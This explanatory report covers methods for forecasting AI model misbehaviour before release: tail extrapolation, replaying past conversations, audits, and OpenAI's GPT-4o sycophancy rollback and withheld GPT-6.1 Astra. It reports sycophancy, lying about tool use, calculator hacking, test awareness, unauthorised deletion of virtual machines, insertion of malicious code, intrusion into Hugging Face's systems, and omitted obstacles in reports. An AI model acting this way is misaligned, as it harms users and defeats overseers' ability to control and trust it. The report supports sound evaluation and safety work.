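The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecast was too low, which is the more dangerous error, in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores was too low in 72% of cases.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average, so a developer could not safely rely on any single forecast. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error in forecasts for 10,000 queries from a factor of about 140 to about 19.

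The second set of experiments is closer to the bank's situation. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts that set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to work in sales, medicine, business and other fields. With each prompt, the model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, to avoid being shut down, or to copy itself or important information elsewhere. The forecast for the worst system prompt was off by a factor of only 1.15 on average, partly because high probabilities leave little room for error. Forecasts of the share of system prompts that would make the model choose the bad option were off by a factor of 11 on average. The researchers caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what it does when it can write freely.

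In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers did sample whole answers, 100 to 500 per query, and checked them for a keyword from the dangerous instructions. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later query did, the forecast was also above 50% three times out of four.

These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. A bank that goes from 1,000 tests to a million conversations is at the edge of that range, and a developer whose model answers billions of queries is far outside it. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend further, but simulating a deployment at that scale would have been too expensive. They also always drew test and deployment queries from the same source, but real users may change their questions as they learn what a model can do, and people who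 want to misuse it certainly will.

### Later tests of the method

An independent test on real conversations went less well. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open-weight models tested, by a factor of 5 to 246.

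The test was harsh because the forecasts came from only 44 prompts and each factor is for the deployment size at which that model's forecast was worst. The score also covers only the first token of a reply, so it doesn't measure how harmful the whole reply would be. When the researchers forecast reply length from 5,000 prompts, their forecasts were too high on average. A tester therefore cannot correct the method by adding a fixed safety margin.

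Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight far beyond the test and that the test contains the kinds of query that will turn out worst. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 such prompts has an 87% chance of containing no attack, while a deployment of 891 will contain about three. If the test contains no attack, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. The model that gave misaligned answers when a user mentioned a fishing trip would cause the same problem, because its answers about road trips showed no sign of misalignment.

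They try to reduce the forecast error by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a large set representing deployment, and trained the model to reduce the error in forecasting the second from the first. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training that changed the model very little cut it by a factor of 3.2, but earlier attempts had left the models unable to give usable replies. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They also warn that a model trained to lower a risk score may do so without becoming safer.

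### Cheaper estimates of small probabilities

Other researchers have worked on the first step, estimating each query's probability, which is expensive when failures are rare. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this altered copy, and weight each harmful answer by

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the altered copy).

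If the altered copy gives a certain answer 2% of the time and the original gives it 0.001% of the time, each occurrence counts as 0.0005 of a failure. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, so the developer could use it but a bank that rents the model could not.

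Angell and colleagues then used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were good, but they extrapolated to only about twice as many queries. The split was also random, so most of the original requests probably had rewordings in both groups, which makes prediction easier than it would be for requests on new subjects.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model rather than an altered copy. While the model is writing, they shift computation towards unfinished answers that seem likely to fail. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies a similar idea to the choice of questions. In school mathematics problems whose numbers could be changed, failures were concentrated in a small set of inputs, so the researchers sampled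 those inputs more heavily and then corrected for the oversampling. Among models that were all more than 99.9% accurate, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4, which would be hard to detect with an ordinary test of a few thousand questions.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that a deployer could run, because it needs only a model's replies. The method finds the worst tenth of replies, for example, then the worst tenth among prompts whose replies are at least that bad, and repeats. Four such steps reach a probability of 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000. With as few as 200 replies, the researchers estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would write extremely long answers. But the prompts were artificial strings of tokens, and the researchers say their figures don't estimate how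 often this happens in use. Estimating that requires a sample of what people really type, and the best source is people's past conversations with an earlier model.

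## Replaying past conversations through an unreleased model

Developers of popular chatbots have millions of past conversations, which OpenAI uses to predict how a new model will behave after release. It gives the unreleased model the openings of conversations people had with the previous model, then counts how often the new model's replies go wrong. Williams and colleagues published this method, called deployment simulation, in June 2026 and compared its forecasts with how the models behaved after release.

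### From an old conversation to a forecast

The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model and delete everything after each selected message. The new model then writes its own reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live service. For example, if a customer had asked about her mortgage rate and insulted the central bank, the new model would see the same message after the same earlier exchanges.

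In the third step, an automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers add any that matter to their list, finalise the instructions that a grading model will follow for each kind, and count the replies that show it. If 30 of 100,000 simulated replies show a fault, the forecast is 30 per 100,000. In the fifth step, after release, the same grader applies the same instructions to real conversations with the new model. The researchers can then check whether the forecast was right, which they can't do with a score on a set of trick questions.

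The method replays only one reply per conversation, so it does not capture how a different answer might have changed the customer's next message. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered disallowed or harmful content, such as hate and unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine mostly covered dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. None of the 20 concerned political opinions, although OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) points out that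 the method could estimate any property of a model's replies.

The researchers used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they removed identifying details. They excluded business accounts and all API traffic. The published error rates therefore do not cover systems such as a bank's assistant, which uses the model through the API.

### Predicting whether a fault will become more common

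The researchers compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI reports the results in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. The test covers nine of the content categories, so three upgrades gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

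The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92% without the number of cases. With only 13, the figure is less certain than it looks. The two methods disagreed in only five of the 13, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of the five concerned extremism. No model had given an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so a test using them could only predict no change. Both methods failed to predict that disallowed sexual content would rise from 53 cases per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.1 to 89 in GPT-5.2.

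Of the 14 smaller changes, the simulation got 8 right and Challenging Prompts got 9. The simulation's advantage was therefore limited to large changes, which developers most need to know about.

### A forecast wrong by a factor of 21

For the rates themselves, the researchers mostly report the multiplicative error, which is the larger of the predicted and observed rates divided by the smaller. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 across the releases. If a fault occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means the forecast was either 15 or about 6.7 times in 100,000.

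The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had searched the web. The observed rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. A service that gives 50,000 replies a day would have about 18 cases a day instead of about one.

The forecast for harassment was 36.5 cases, and the actual figure was 63.4. It missed by nearly as many cases, but by a factor of only 1.7. A service that had prepared for 18 cases a day and got 32 would probably have had roughly the right staff and filters in place, while one that had prepared for a single case might have had none.

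To find the source of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in the live service, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment or from chance. Comparing this replay with the one that used GPT-5.2's conversations showed how much the older conversations mattered. The environment caused most of the large errors, and with a perfect environment the largest error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the problem was their software for generating replies, which differed from the live service's and which they have since changed.

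A forecast that takes much less work is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The table compares the two for some of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of the simulation | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
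| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have learned from GPT-5.2's record. But over all 20 categories, the median error was about 1.5 for both methods. Williams and colleagues had publicly recorded their claim that the simulation would do better before seeing the results, which did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation came closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

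This is also weak evidence against the simulation, because the preregistered score gives common faults a lot of weight, and the simulation would have had the better total if fabricated facts were excluded. The result does show that the method isn't an obvious improvement on last month's figures when two successive models behave much alike, but a developer doesn't know beforehand whether they will.

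The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on April 20, and began looking at the live results on April 21. The table shows the revised forecasts, which were made before the researchers saw the live results but after the release. A developer deciding whether to release a model would have only pre-release forecasts like the original ones. With those, the simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts could easily have been chance (p = 0.13). With the revised forecasts, p was 0.006, but it rose to 0.047 after an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates was corrected, and the researchers do not count that as confirmation.

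### Searching for faults that nobody has listed

Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers know of in ChatGPT conversations from this period. They later ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show this behaviour, and found it, so OpenAI could have known about it before the launch. But it was also the most frequent form of misaligned behaviour in the study, which made it easy to find.

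The audit of real conversations found no new faults in GPT-5.4. A fault with a rate of 0.003% should occur about 20 times in 700,000 conversations and is very unlikely to occur fewer than ten times. The audit therefore rules out new faults above that rate, if it detects every fault that occurs at least ten times. The researchers assumed that it does, and their only support for this is the calculator case, which they call limited evidence.

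### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

Replay also reduces evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which is a problem in most other tests. A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would with a customer. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness by having GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work, each in a fresh session, as real use or a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of production traffic and 5.1% of simulated conversations.

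The traditional tests ranged from competition mathematics and software repairs to scenarios designed to elicit deception. Exam-style questions and requests to produce a file named "solution.py" often made them recognizable as tests. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests came largely from users trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

The other measurements used the reasoning the model wrote while it worked. Monitors looked for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or oversee the model. They found it in 0.12% of production traffic but in 62% to 76% of transcripts from the two groups of alignment tests. Explicit remarks about being in an alignment test were rarer, appearing in 0.018% of production traffic and 1.2% to 27% of the alignment test transcripts. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

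The 99% figure shows that a reader told to look for differences between traditional tests and real use can find them. It does not show that GPT-5.2 noticed the differences while it was working, let alone that it changed its behaviour. Recognising that a mathematics exam is an exam is also no cause for concern in itself. The model's written reasoning is better evidence. The monitors judged that awareness of being tested influenced decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated conversations, but they inferred this from what the model wrote. Measuring the influence would require an experiment that changes whether the model believes it is in a test while keeping the task the same.

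There is some evidence that the effect is real. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, and cites work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3. But awareness doesn't necessarily make a model behave better. According to Transformer, a news site about AI, the UK's AI Security Institute saw GPT-6 Astra try to get malicious code accepted into a simulated codebase, and noted that the model often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. The model might have held back in a real codebase, but the institute added that in earlier incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before overstepping their instructions in the real world.

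### When the model has to use tools

The text of a conversation is enough to replay an ordinary chat, but not one in which the model takes actions. Suppose the bank wants to replay a request to move a customer's standing orders to a new account. If the unreleased model has access to the live system, it may move the orders a second time or move the wrong ones. If it has no access, it cannot do the job. A faithful replay would need a copy of the system that shows every account as it stood on the day of the request.

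OpenAI's answer is to have another language model simulate the tools. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees and gave the simulating model four aids: the record of the original session, the code at the time, a database of past tool requests and responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

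When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were just about within the margin of error of the real ones, which a convincing imitation alone would not guarantee. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a second check. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's new flagship, would take serious unauthorised actions more often than GPT-5.5 did, and monitoring of employees' real sessions showed a similar increase. In one session, an employee had allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines. When it could not find them, it picked three others without asking, killed their running processes and removed working copies of code. The imitation was good but no longer indistinguishable from real sessions, as Sol, which was also the judge in this round, mistook the simulated session for the real one 42% of the time.

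### Forecasts in later system cards

For ChatGPT, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through both GPT-5.5 and Sol and compared the two simulations, so that flaws common to both would largely cancel out. OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that disallowed responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It also expected Sol to misrepresent finished work about 30% less often, and found no calculator hacking. OpenAI used a lenient threshold for these changes (p below 0.1) and did not correct for the number of comparisons. At that threshold, about two of every 20 unchanged categories would appear to have changed by chance.

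The card includes no comparison of the previous forecasts with live rates, because OpenAI had changed the simulation too much since GPT-5.5's system card for the comparison to be fair. OpenAI promised to make such checks a priority. In July, therefore, GPT-5.4 was still the only model for which OpenAI had published a comparison of blind forecasts with live results. The accuracy figures also all come from OpenAI's staff, who tested the company's models with its own graders on conversations that outsiders cannot see.

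The choice of grader matters more than the forecast errors suggest, because the forecast and the check both rely on the same grader. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high.

Grading becomes harder still if a model's written reasoning reveals less, because the grader relies on that reasoning for several categories. For example, it can recognise a fabricated fact because the model's reasoning indicates that the claim is untrue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But it also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Fewer flags could therefore mean better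 behaviour, less revealing reasoning or some of each. Astra also behaved better in other OpenAI tests, and OpenAI saw it evade monitors mainly when instructed to. Even so, the lower count is less reassuring than it would be if both models' reasoning were equally revealing.

### Requests that nobody has made yet

A replay contains only what people asked the old model. This is a reasonable guide to the first weeks after an upgrade, but usage changes over time. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical fault varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

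New abilities are harder to allow for. If the bank's old assistant could not act on accounts, few customers will have asked it to, so a replay will provide almost no evidence of how the new one handles such requests. After a model's release, customers discover what it can do and write different messages.

Replaying conversations can also miss very rare faults. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and a fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. The researchers suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, as in the methods for estimating rare failures described earlier, but they still want adversarial tests for the worst cases.

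### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators do not have ChatGPT's logs, but they can use WildChat, a set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would show more of a given fault were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

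The replay worked surprisingly well for conversations that were two to three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that about two thirds of the sample contained no more than two user messages and that 3% consisted of a single greeting. Yet the replay still brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate. Across five OpenAI models, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate. This is accurate enough to tell a common fault from a very rare one, but not to plan a bank's staffing.

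Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error across the eight misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, though it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty. They also report errors about 37 times as large in six categories linked to tools and longer tasks. That figure must come from a different measure, since those six are among the eight that averaged 3.6. Still, it makes sense that short chats from 2023 are a poor guide to how a model handles tools.

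Researchers can also use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the ranking with o3 and got almost the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

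An evaluator without a developer's private data can therefore estimate roughly how often a model misbehaves in ordinary chat. To do this before release, the evaluator needs the developer to grant access to the model. Only the developer can compare the estimate with how the model behaves in use.

### The bank's own conversations

A deployer can replay its own customers' conversations, in the languages they write, with its own system prompt. It usually has to wait until the developer offers the new model through the API, but it can still run the replay before any customer sees the model's replies.

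The bank could take 100,000 past messages, about two days' worth at one message per conversation, and run them through both the old model and the new one. If the rate of false fees has gone from one in 10,000 to one in 500, the old model will produce about 10 and the new one about 200. The bank will then see the problem before it switches. It can also add a grader for political comment, which OpenAI's 20 categories don't cover. The bank needs the right to use its customers' messages this way, and someone has to check a sample of the grader's results by hand.

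The digital bank Nubank already uses simulations to screen its AI customer service agents. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a paper by its team, describes batches of 100 simulated conversations that finish in under ten minutes. The agent chooses its tools as it would in service, but tools that depend on or change customers' data return invented responses in the right format. The screening caught failed tool requests and a configuration that lacked the software needed to read such requests. A hundred conversations are enough to find a fault that affects everyone, but far too few to measure a rare one. Nubank still combines the simulation with live evaluation before deciding whether to deploy an agent.

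Most of Nubank's engineering effort went into connecting the simulation to its own systems and keeping the two aligned. A bank that replays old messages would have similar work to do. If a customer asked about a fee in March and the bank raised the fee in June, the bank has to give the model March's price list or give the grader June's. Otherwise the grader will mark a correct fee as false.

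## How developers decide whether to release a model

A developer might replay past conversations and predict that a new model will make up facts in 300 of every 100,000 replies, but must still decide whether that rate is low enough for release. Developers also run several other checks before they decide, and each can reveal faults that the others miss.

A test affects the release decision only if a bad result can stop the launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a failed ChatGPT update, reports that tests able to block a launch at the time mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Staff also measured how often models made things up or deceived people, but used the results more to track progress than to block launches.

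### What each check can reveal

A fixed test set puts the same questions to every version, so a lower score points to a change in the model. In 2025 OpenAI's sets covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, among other things. The range is now wider. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model released in September 2026, has sections on whether the model follows restrictions, heeds warnings and avoids deceiving users about its coding. Another test involves a broken search tool, presumably to see whether the model reports that the search failed. All of these tests check for faults that somebody had already thought of.

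Test results also depend on the model's settings. For an August 2026 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for the vast majority of use. It ran its ability tests at the highest setting to measure the most the models could do. If a bank runs its assistant at a medium setting, neither group of tests covers that setting.

Before a launch, OpenAI's experienced model designers also spend a lot of time talking to the new model, in sessions they call "vibe checks". The designers can notice faults that nobody has named yet, such as a tone that becomes irritating after ten messages. But their impressions are hard to weigh against test scores, and they can't hold enough conversations to find rare faults.

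In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people or programs try to make the model misbehave. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested it against jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but not that ordinary users will encounter it.

Automated audits can cover far more conversations than a developer's staff could hold. In a typical audit, one language model plays the user in conversations with the model being tested, and another reads the transcripts and flags misconduct. To look for flattery, a developer might tell the first model to pose as a user who is leaving a job to sell ice sculptures, to sound more and more excited, and to start again with a different plan if the tested model raises sensible objections. The developer describes a suspected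 problem instead of writing a list of questions, so the audit can turn up replies that nobody would have thought to test for.

How much a clean audit proves depends on its detection rate d, the chance that it finds a fault that is there. If the chance of a serious fault was f before the audit, the chance after a clean result is

f(1 − d)/(1 − fd).

If a model has a 20% chance of having a serious fault and an audit detects 60% of such faults, a clean audit lowers the chance to 9%. A developer can measure an audit's detection rate by deliberately training known faults into copies of a model and counting how many the audit finds. OpenAI's audit of replayed conversations passed one similar test when it found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. But one success in one attempt is compatible with almost any detection rate, since even an audit that finds only 5% of faults succeeds about once in 20 attempts.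 At that rate, a clean audit would lower a 20% chance of a serious fault only to 19%.

Outside evaluators run tests that the developer did not design. In 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then built a test based on the incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it oversteps its limits. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 48% of cases when run without its normal safeguards, and that Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute saw Astra try to get malicious code accepted into a simulated codebase. Both results can be right because the situations differ, but anyone who saw only OpenAI's result would have judged Astra too favorably.

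Outside evaluators misjudge models too. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which a model has to obtain the administrator's encrypted password, and expected it to remain unsolved for at least several months. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which relays a report in The Guardian, says that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at an average cost of about $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, also succeeded every time, though more slowly, while earlier OpenAI models never did. A model with a success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so the true rate on this network is probably higher than that. The tested version had no safeguards against cyberattacks, so the result does not show what a customer could get the public version to do.

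In a small user trial, or A/B test, the developer gives the new model to some users and tracks how often they click thumbs up or thumbs down, which of two answers they prefer, and how they use the service. The results show what users like, which may differ from what is good for them.

A gradual release extends the trial to more people. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to give it to paying ChatGPT users within days. According to Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 in its work and coding products, then added it to ordinary ChatGPT conversations a week later for paying customers only, with no date set for free users. The week between the two releases gave OpenAI a chance to find common faults in real use.

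### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. If a user was about to put his savings into a friend's restaurant, for example, it might have praised the plan instead of asking about the lease, as the old version would have done.

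OpenAI builds such an update from many small changes to post-training. Staff test these separately, combine them and evaluate the resulting model. This update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

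Changes to a model that each pass testing on their own can still lead to flattering replies when combined. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 2 points higher than a flattering one, and three changes each shift the balance towards flattery by 0.8 points (these figures are invented). The frank reply still scores 1.2 points higher after any one change, but the flattering reply scores 0.4 points higher after all three.

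OpenAI's review of the combined model could have caught the sycophancy, but none of its launch tests tracked it. The company's published behaviour rules discouraged sycophancy, staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related issues such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had yet become part of the launch process. The new model generally did well on the test sets, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like it.

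A larger trial would only have made the misleading result look more certain. If 10,000 people each compared an old answer with a new one and 54% preferred the new one, the standard error would be about 0.5 percentage points, and the result would be eight standard errors above an even split. People would almost certainly prefer the new answers, but they might prefer them because the answers were flattering.

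Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, partly because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update on the strength of good metrics, despite the unease of a few people who could not quite explain it. It later described this as the wrong decision.

OpenAI watched early use for two days. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems. Users had the flattering model for three to five days, depending on when they received the update and when OpenAI reversed it.

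In its first statement, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later also blamed the combined effect of the changes and the missing test. The later account is more useful to other developers, because any of them may combine changes that looked harmless separately.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to block launches over faults such as fabrication, deception, unreliability and personality problems, even if the only evidence was indirect or an expert's impression and A/B tests looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would give more weight to experts' conversations with a model. In some cases, it would let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch. It would also announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update because it expected the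 changes to be fairly subtle.

OpenAI seems largely to have kept the last promise, which is the easiest to check. Its *Deployment safety* page lists separate safety documents for small updates, including one to GPT-6 Luna on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on October 7, covers an update to two existing models and includes tests of whether they deceive users. In early 2025, such tests mostly did not determine whether a model was launched, even if it was new.

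It is less clear what happened to the sycophancy tests. The system card for GPT-6 Astra has no heading for sycophancy in its sections on health, hallucinations and alignment, although a test could appear under another name. The tests in one section on mental health use simulated users who pressure the model over a conversation. These could catch a model that encourages someone's despair, but probably not one that praises a bad business plan.

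OpenAI lets some customers try models early. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that early users of GPT-6.2 Astra found its code tidier and corrected it less often. This does not establish whether ordinary volunteers can also take part, as "opt-in" implied. Business customers who check code may not notice how the model talks to a lonely teenager.

The promise to block launches over personality faults can only work for faults that developers notice before launch. About six months after the promise, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 without noticing its goblin problem.

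### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release on September 28. *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model had acted deceptively, taken actions without users' permission and failed to disclose accurately what it had done. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did not meet the company's standards for staying within its authorised scope and reporting its actions openly.

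Overstepping does more harm when the assistant also fails to report it. Suppose a bank's assistant has permission only to move a customer's standing orders to a new account, but it also closes the old one. If it tells her, she can complain and have the account reopened. If it reports only that it moved the standing orders, she may not find out until her salary payment is rejected. If the assistant oversteps in one job in 100 and admits it half the time, then over 10,000 jobs, 50 customers will have a problem they don't know about.

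OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, which had never overstepped its limits in the company's new test. A perfect score for one version therefore doesn't guarantee that the next will be acceptable. GPT-6.1 may have failed in different tests, so its cancellation doesn't prove that it was worse than Astra in the same situations.

GPT-4o's test results had been good, and the warning came from a few testers' impressions. With GPT-6.1, the tests revealed faults of a kind that OpenAI had promised to treat as a reason to stop a launch. The company had also seen what such faults could lead to when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems earlier in the year. Its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 is therefore evidence that it will withhold a flagship model when its own tests show serious misconduct. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would now withhold a model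 because a few experts felt uneasy about it, which it failed to do in 2025.

The two decisions also harmed different people. The GPT-4o decision harmed users, and nobody has counted how many acted on bad advice. Withholding GPT-6.1 first harmed OpenAI and customers who wanted a better model. OpenAI had planned a release in October, but the next version of Astra came out on November 17. By then, according to Mynavi News, two competitors had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some measures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did better on some coding benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and cost less at launch.

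OpenAI withheld only the Astra model of that generation, so it could still sell the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol in the meantime, at the same API prices as GPT-6.2 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A developer with only one product would have found the decision to withhold it much harder.

### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6.2

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says that OpenAI wanted to establish stronger safeguards in the time between the two models. The company had briefly paused training of its most capable systems and recently resumed it, after cutting off the models' internet access.

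OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 because of its faults, and GPT-6.2 did not simply fix them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly in longer tasks where a model acts on its own, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this passage in his review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

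Leaving out obstacles is close to the reporting fault that helped lead OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1. Suppose a customer asks her bank's assistant to move 20 payments to a new account, and the gas company rejects the change. If the assistant reports that it has moved her payments and doesn't mention the gas bill, every statement in the report may be true, but she will miss a payment. The card compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the last version on sale, so customers can see whether they are getting something better or worse than they had, but not how much OpenAI improved on GPT-6.1.

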